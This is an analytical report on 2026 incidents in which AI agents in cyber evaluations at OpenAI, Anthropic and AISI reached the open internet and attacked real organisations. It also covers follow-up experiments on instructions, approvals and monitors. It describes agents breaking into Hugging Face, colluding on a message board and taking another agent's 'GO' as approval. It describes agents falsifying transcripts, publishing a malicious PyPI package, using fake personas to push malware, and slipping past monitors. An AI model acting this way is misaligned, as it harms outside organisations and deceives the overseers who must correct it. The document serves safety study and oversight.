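OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. They should have had no access to the open internet, but they got out through previously unknown flaws in a service inside the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach, a blogger who went through Hugging Face's report, gives a total of 17,613 actions.

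A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran without three safeguards used in OpenAI's products: classifiers that block hacking, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company also did not run its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these evaluations. That left the isolation of the test environment as the main safeguard.

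Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one paused before running code there for that reason. Another agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had set up among themselves. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on without approval from a person.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the July attack. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. That month, agents also used other people's Hugging Face login tokens, which they had found exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the attack.

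On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents then used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff in June.

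The decision on 27 June looks like the clearest missed chance. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, the on-call staff had the alert and knew which evaluation had caused it. Stopping that run would not have prevented the later ones, but it might have led someone to ask why the agents were writing to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

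On 9 July, agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing platform. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the intruder had reached any of its data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

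OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eight days after the first data left Hugging Face. It concerned agents attacking OpenAI's internal network, not the data taken from Hugging Face. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. By the time they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI even if OpenAI had not contacted it. OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of research models, but they later found another version still in use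 and shut it down on 29 July.

### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day.

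All three happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by the security company Irregular. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released products.

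In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the fictional target had the same name. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) adds that the model deleted records.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

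In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own once it identified the application as unrelated to the test, but Anthropic's later re-runs suggest that this was partly luck.

Anthropic missed a fourth incident in its first search because it overlooked some of the runs that had internet access. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for review by METR, a research non-profit. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Giving the agent a way to give up might have prevented the incident.

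Anthropic does not describe anyone stopping any of the seven runs. The PyPI run ended when the session timed out, while the agent was preparing another malicious package. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching live would have had plenty of time to step in.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about large incidents, but it does not rule out milder ones or any that Claude misread.

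In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the prompts had misled the models. In a later assessment, it also blamed the models for reasoning in a biased way about whether their targets were real and for acting recklessly.

### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI was comparing seven models on two cyber ranges. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they did not have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved.

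AISI's prompts stated a scope, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026), which published its own account because one of its models was involved, says the prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. The prompt did not explain how they could use the internet or tell them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, AISI had also supplied the wrong prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so this mistake is only part of the explanation.

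In the most serious run, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into myNetwork, a real network-scanning program. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent had wrongly concluded that the program's developer was connected to the test. It invented people to vouch for the code and emailed two developers to persuade them to accept it. Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical report.

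On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and no monitor was checking the agents' actions as they happened.

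AISI then suspended its staff's access to Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI heard about its model's involvement on 3 August, six days after the alert and a day before AISI published its report.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the models, because many were part of one agent's long effort, so runs are a better measure. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, which implies that the other nine runs used Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

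With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10 to 36 per cent for Mythos 5, and from almost zero to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, although even these ranges assume they were. Agents left accounts and messages that later agents found and used, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

### One supplier, several developers

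Irregular's faulty test environment also affected OpenAI. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that the company's models had broken into a real website during a capture-the-flag test. As in Anthropic's tests, the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

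In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by US Representative Ted Lieu's office, says that a configuration mistake by an independent testing company had given the model internet access.

Developers use outside testers partly for an independent check, but when several developers use the same one, a single mistake can remove the isolation from all their tests. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July. Trying to reach the internet from inside each test machine before the first run would probably have revealed it.

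### How long the testers took to notice

The delays below run from the first known action against the outside organisation to the moment when the tester's staff noticed something wrong:

| Case | First action, 2026 | Staff noticed | Delay | What alerted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | An alert about other activity |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |
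| Anthropic, earliest of the other three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 to 4 months | A search of old transcripts |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | Unusual data transfers |

OpenAI made the connection ten days after the break-in at Modal's customer and nine days after the first theft at Hugging Face. Its staff had seen the agents' message board well before either event, so OpenAI's problem was less a lack of information than how people used the information they had.

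Even the shortest delay in the table is long compared with the time the agents needed. OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Mythos 5's package was on PyPI for about an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. Staff who checked the logs every morning would have caught the agents at Hugging Face earlier than OpenAI did, but perhaps too late to prevent most of the damage.

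OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so detecting it is weaker evidence that they work than detecting a new incident would be.

### People outside the tests

While AISI's agent was still running, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across its proposed change to myNetwork as he looked for software projects to help with. He publicly warned the project's maintainer that the change contained hidden malware.

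The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to agree with itself and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent. He told Reuters that the replies had made him doubt his conclusion (Carrier Management, 2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons.

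Demir and the maintainer had no special access or warning. They succeeded through ordinary good practice. One tested suspicious code safely, and the other refused to merge it despite apparent support from other users. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A tired volunteer with a long queue of reports, like those Stenberg describes at curl, might have accepted the change.

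Hugging Face's staff limited the damage by cutting off access six days before OpenAI's alert. Their response may not be the only reason the attack ended, because many of the agents stopped early on 12 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not establish why they stopped.

Automated defences had mixed results. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package by themselves, and GitHub, the site that hosts myNetwork's code, suspended one of the AISI agents' accounts. But Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the PyPI package belonged to security companies that automatically download new packages to check them for malware. The agent got credentials from one of these scanners and used them to break into that company's database.

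When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by its first three incidents, the two it managed to reach had not detected the activity. Testers therefore can't rely on affected organisations to report a problem, even when an agent has stolen their data.

### Why the reports can't give a rate for ordinary use

The incidents show that an agent given a hacking task can attack outsiders without being told to. How often this happens depends heavily on the test. At AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in 8 per cent of runs, nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first search, which found six such runs in 141,006.

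AISI and Anthropic both tested Mythos 5, so the models alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Every AISI agent had internet access and a very hard task. Anthropic's total includes every run in which staff thought Claude could have got online, and in many of those runs Claude may have had no reason to do so. Four of Anthropic's six cases also came from the same test, where the fictional company's name happened to match a real one.

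OpenAI's case is even harder to turn into a rate. METR reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. If there were at least 20,000 agents, at most about 3.5 per cent joined. But the agents recruited and instructed each other, so this was closer to one event involving 700 agents than to 700 separate decisions. Without the message board, far fewer might have joined.

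Ordinary customers rarely ask an agent to attack anything, and they use models with the safeguards on. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely under those conditions, and AISI has seen no clear indication of it outside testing. Both judgements are plausible, but the lack of reports is weak support for them, because a company that has never looked for incidents would have none to report. Anthropic found its own only by searching for them, which it did only because OpenAI had disclosed one.

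### Outside reviewers

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to examine how its agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first so it could answer questions about the data and then so it could give them a more complete set. METR took no payment, although the reviewers used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models.

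METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had a way to produce the right answer, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got it as well. This corrected early accounts, including The Decoder's, which had said that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers.

The reviewers also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records, but the disagreement matters because investigators use transcripts to reconstruct what happened, and Anthropic's searches relied on them entirely.

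OpenAI set a narrow scope for METR's review. The review did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or how OpenAI's staff had investigated. The reviewers could explain what the agents did in July, but they did not assess why staff had let the run continue on 27 June, so the only public explanation for that decision comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was cut. It also admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. Because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, the reviewers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

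Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the reviewers, which should make it easier to examine decisions by staff as well as by models. AISI, which usually tests other organisations' models, also plans to have METR review its own incident. In August, AISI and METR were still working out what that review would cover.

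## Experiments on instructions, approvals and monitoring

The incident reports explain what happened, but they can't show whether a clearer instruction, a person approving actions or a working monitor would have changed the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of this in August and September 2026 by replaying or simulating their incidents. The results are most detailed for instructions. The best figures on approvals come from ordinary coding work, because nobody was approving the agents' actions in the test runs.

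### Re-running an incident with one thing changed

Anthropic's researchers had transcripts of what each model read, wrote and did. For a re-run, they cut a transcript at a chosen moment, changed something the model had just seen, and let the model continue. They repeated this many times and had another AI model judge whether the harmful action still occurred. When a re-run lasted several steps, a Claude model simulated the replies from outside computers, so no real company was at risk.

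Since the rest of the transcript stays the same, a difference between edited and unedited re-runs is fairly good evidence that the edit caused it. The rates are less reliable. The grader may be too strict or too lenient, and the model starts each re-run with a long record of its own earlier actions, which may make it more likely to continue them.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In the re-runs, Anthropic measured how often the model touched the real company's website after seeing different evidence:

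| Evidence added | Any contact with the site | Scans, changes or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, presumably because the model already assumed it was. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked, the model described the company as real 89 per cent of the time and reported having permission 75 per cent of the time. It mostly assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise.

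The researchers then asked Opus 4.7 who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system. The model conceded every time that it did not. Yet in the re-runs, it considered in its reasoning whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. It could evidently work out that it had no permission, but it almost never checked unless asked.

Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package, was much harder to deter. At the moment it committed to that plan, the researchers added signs that it was on the real internet. These raised the share of re-runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time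 and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent of the time.

The researchers stopped every upload of the package by the model's original route only when they added a line stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet and not a copy. In 22 per cent of the re-runs with this line, the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

### How long a reminder lasts

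Anthropic also reminded Mythos 5, near the points where it had acted harmfully, that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read. The figure fell to 55 per cent when one further step came after the reminder, and to 40 per cent when three did. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. The models in the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern.

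This is a problem for anyone who states the scope once and leaves. The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions, so an instruction given at the start could be more than a thousand actions old by the time it mattered. AISI's results are consistent with this. Its prompts stated a scope, but Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, though some of those runs had the wrong prompt.

Permission to give up may help as much as a prohibition. Anthropic's unreleased research model had started attacking strangers' systems after its assigned target shut down. In re-runs, the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the re-runs began at the point where it found its target gone, it quit within four steps every time. When they began later, after it had reasoned at length about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten steps only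 40 per cent of the time. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its own incident, but the command did not work.

OpenAI found a similar connection with impossible tasks. Before the Hugging Face attack, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Agents with a solvable task had much less reason to look for help, but this doesn't prove that a way to stop would have prevented the attack.

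A model may use an exit on tasks that are difficult but possible, which is a serious drawback for someone measuring the limits of its ability.

### The hundredfold reduction at OpenAI

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that these attempts could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request). The agents that attacked Hugging Face had run without OpenAI's production system prompts.

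The effect is very large but hard to interpret. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the figure doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. "Could fall" may also describe the best case, and OpenAI's account doesn't include the starting rate.

A hundredfold reduction may also leave too many agents. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents tried to break into something, that would be 1,000 agents, and the reduction would still leave ten. In July, one agent set up the main message board and about 1,200 eventually used it, so ten could be enough to start something similar, although agents running with the same production settings would presumably be less willing to join.

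### Replicating the incidents in simulation

Re-runs begin in the middle of somebody else's story, so Anthropic also built simulations that began from scratch. In one, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the only way to do so lay outside the stated scope. An AI auditor played the outside world. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another set of simulations, about ordinary programming and data work, it counted attempts to cross the boundary of the sandbox:

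| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest models in the test, did far better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but on severely harmful actions they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and possibly worse. The first column therefore seems to show one very bad model followed by a return to roughly the earlier level, rather than steady progress. The second column gives better grounds for optimism. It also shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, which contradicts Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as the model most likely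 to do so.

The 82 per cent rate is a poor forecast of behaviour elsewhere, because the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and the task had no legitimate solution. In AISI's test, which used the real internet, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of runs, about a quarter of the simulated rate. The two tests differ in too many ways to identify what caused the gap.

A more basic problem with simulations is that they may not show how a model would behave in reality. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when their reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct in a simulation. A model that behaves badly because it has recognized a test might behave well in a real situation, but it might also mistake that situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did in April's real incident.

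The ranking also depends on the scenario. Anthropic had newer models take over three real transcripts just before the harmful decision. Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of attempts on each. Opus 5 would have looked safe on the Mythos 5 transcript alone, where it held back every time, but it almost never held back on the research model's transcript.

In a third simulation, modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38 per cent of runs. This suggests that training affects whether a model attacks. However, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the real attack, so the simulation is weak evidence of how safe another developer's released models are.

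### The dispute over causes

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure because the models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company believed them. By September it had added recklessness and biased reasoning to the causes, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence to justify continuing. Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

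In one of several experiments, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody asked the model during the incident whether the evidence was real, and in 27 per cent of actions it did not address the question. But in the other 72 per cent it called the environment a simulation, so it usually reached the opposite conclusion from the copies.

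Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told that its operators would not read the answer, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools' output included a sign that the model was registering those surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the output can contain made-up details.

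The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes the opposite view and blames "the evaluation supply chain". All four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's misconfigured tests, and the article argues that the model followed its instructions on a false premise. It has a point, since Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented every incident. But an open connection explains only how the models could reach outsiders, not why Mythos 5 acted harmfully in 82 per cent of simulated runs and Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent of the same scenario, or why Mythos 5 kept going when the evidence became clearer.

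A decision that people made months earlier may partly explain this. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and leaving the obstacle alone. Staff suspected that these exercises made the model lazy. For the second version, Anthropic dropped them and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It released the second version, which employees found much more usable and which did only slightly worse on the safety tests.

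Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to remove the exercises. It later trained a version with more of them, which averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company still hasn't found a single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes for recent models. They did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that training was not directly rewarding them.

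In October, AISI (2026) similarly reported that failures of alignment had contributed to its own incident. It defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as people intend, including within the limits they set. AISI also insists that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, examined the incident separately. The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, the improvement in Anthropic's table could disappear outside a test.

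METR found that agents at OpenAI had clear instructions to use only one specified flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined the attack anyway. A false belief cannot explain this. METR concluded that the agents expected the attack to help the group's research into cheating, and that they had a general inclination to help their peers.

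METR also found that the benchmark had contributed. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and an impossible task pushes an agent to search widely for a way to cheat. OpenAI gives a broadly similar account, blaming cheating, persistence on hopeless tasks, unauthorised communication and agents' willingness to adopt each other's goals. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

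*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for thinking its problem is mostly prosaic and for publishing a technical report that quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. The complaint about employees is harder to answer than the one about the models, which is partly unfair because OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes the agents at some length.

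METR's evidence on this dispute is limited. It could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and its investigation did not cover the behaviour's origins in training. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model had joined the attack. METR did not notice the model lying, but found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could have made the agents look better than they were.

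The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. It had no such access for its October review of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review therefore cannot confirm the re-run experiments, which Anthropic's staff designed, ran and graded.

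### What people do when an agent asks permission

One possible remedy is to have people approve an agent's actions during a run. The best public data on how people use such approvals come from Claude Code, which by default asks before it takes many kinds of action. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of these requests.

That approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent, but so would someone who refused one request in 100 at random without reading any. Judging the checkpoint requires knowing what share of the harmful requests people refuse, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

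Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving each action, according to usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

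This is a sensible way to supervise a colleague, and probably a good way to supervise an agent that is editing one's own code, but it depends on the person noticing trouble in time. Someone can usually undo a coding mistake the next day, but interrupting an agent after it has copied another company's passwords does not reverse the theft.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much activity a human monitor might have to review. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 142 hours, or three and a half working weeks, to read them. The attack lasted about two and a half days, so keeping up would have taken at least seven people on eight-hour shifts, even if the events had arrived evenly and none had needed more than 30 seconds.

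Many of the 17,000 logged events were probably trivial, and a logged event is not the same as a request for approval. If only one in 100 needed a person's attention, reading those 170 would take less than an hour and a half. But something would first have to pick out the right 170, and the usefulness of the person's judgement would depend on that selection.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, after which the agent can try something else. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, the software prompts the user. Anthropic replayed its incidents through auto mode and found that it would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's.

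These rates imply very different waits before a person hears anything. If each action has an independent chance *p* of being blocked, the average number of actions before three blocks in a row is (1 − *p*³) / ((1 − *p*)*p*³):

| Model | Share of actions blocked | Average actions before the user is asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 11 |
| Research model | 7% | About 3,100 |

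The research model's entire run had about 1,330 actions, so on this estimate the software would probably never have prompted the user. Real blocks are likely to cluster around the most dangerous steps, so the prompt would come sooner. Blocking an action would also have changed what the agent did next. In Anthropic's limited re-runs, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up on the real target.

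Nobody has tested what the user would then have answered. Someone running a hacking exercise expects alarming requests and might well approve one that named an unfamiliar company. The request should therefore show whose system the agent is about to touch and who has authorised it, since an expert would want to check both.

The software must also check that a person gave the approval. One of OpenAI's agents paused over the attack on Hugging Face and then accepted a "GO" from another agent. Interruptions need follow-up too, and ending the run is safer than correcting the agent and leaving it unsupervised. Anthropic's scope reminder worked much like a supervisor interrupting, and three steps later it stopped Mythos 5 less than half the time.

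### What the monitors would have caught

A monitor can watch far more than a person can, and both developers replayed their incidents to see what theirs would have noticed. Anthropic tried four kinds on three of its incidents:

| Safeguard | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocked | Blocked | Mostly missed |
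| Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged | Probably missed | Flagged |
| New live monitors for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the classifiers flagged the task as hacking almost as soon as they received the instructions. They would have stopped the attack on the real company by stopping the whole test, including the legitimate part. Testers switch them off for that reason, so they are useful for protecting the public from misuse by ordinary customers but not for supervising authorised work.

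The offline monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only around 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, so it would probably have missed the incident Anthropic considers most serious. A different set-up of the same monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic is trying to make the monitor more robust.

The live monitors' perfect record deserves less weight because Anthropic built them after the incidents, to detect a kind of misconduct it had already studied. The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement that its improved monitoring would have caught its agents before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps.

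Neither company says how often these monitors would raise a false alarm in a normal week. The false alarm rate affects whether people respond to alerts. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a developer that launched 20,000 agents would get 20 false alarms, which staff could investigate. If it wrongly flagged one in 50, there would be 400, and a real alert could easily go unchecked over a weekend. In June, a tool at OpenAI raised an alert and on-call staff looked into it, but the run continued.

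Many of these monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and that reasoning is becoming less dependable. Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

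AISI also reports discouraging results for the natural fallback, monitors that see only a model's actions. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past such a monitor more often than earlier ones. The models were following instructions, so the experiment measures their ability rather than their inclination. AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

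## Who may use these models, and what rules now apply

Monitors miss some attacks, and people approve most of what an agent asks for, so a lot depends on what people decide before a run starts. Since April 2026, AI developers have chosen which customers get their strongest hacking models. After the summer's incidents, the developers and AISI also changed how they test those models. These organisations set most of the rules themselves, and outsiders have checked very few of them.

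### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April, Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. It later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries.

On 6 October, Anthropic announced that existing Glasswing members would move into the top tier of a larger scheme with three levels of access. The current terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

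| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
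| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. This rightly requires a human decision before each test, but Anthropic mostly has to trust the company's confirmation. Anthropic can check an applicant's identity or professional certificate in a public register, but it is much harder to check who owns the machine that an agent is attacking.

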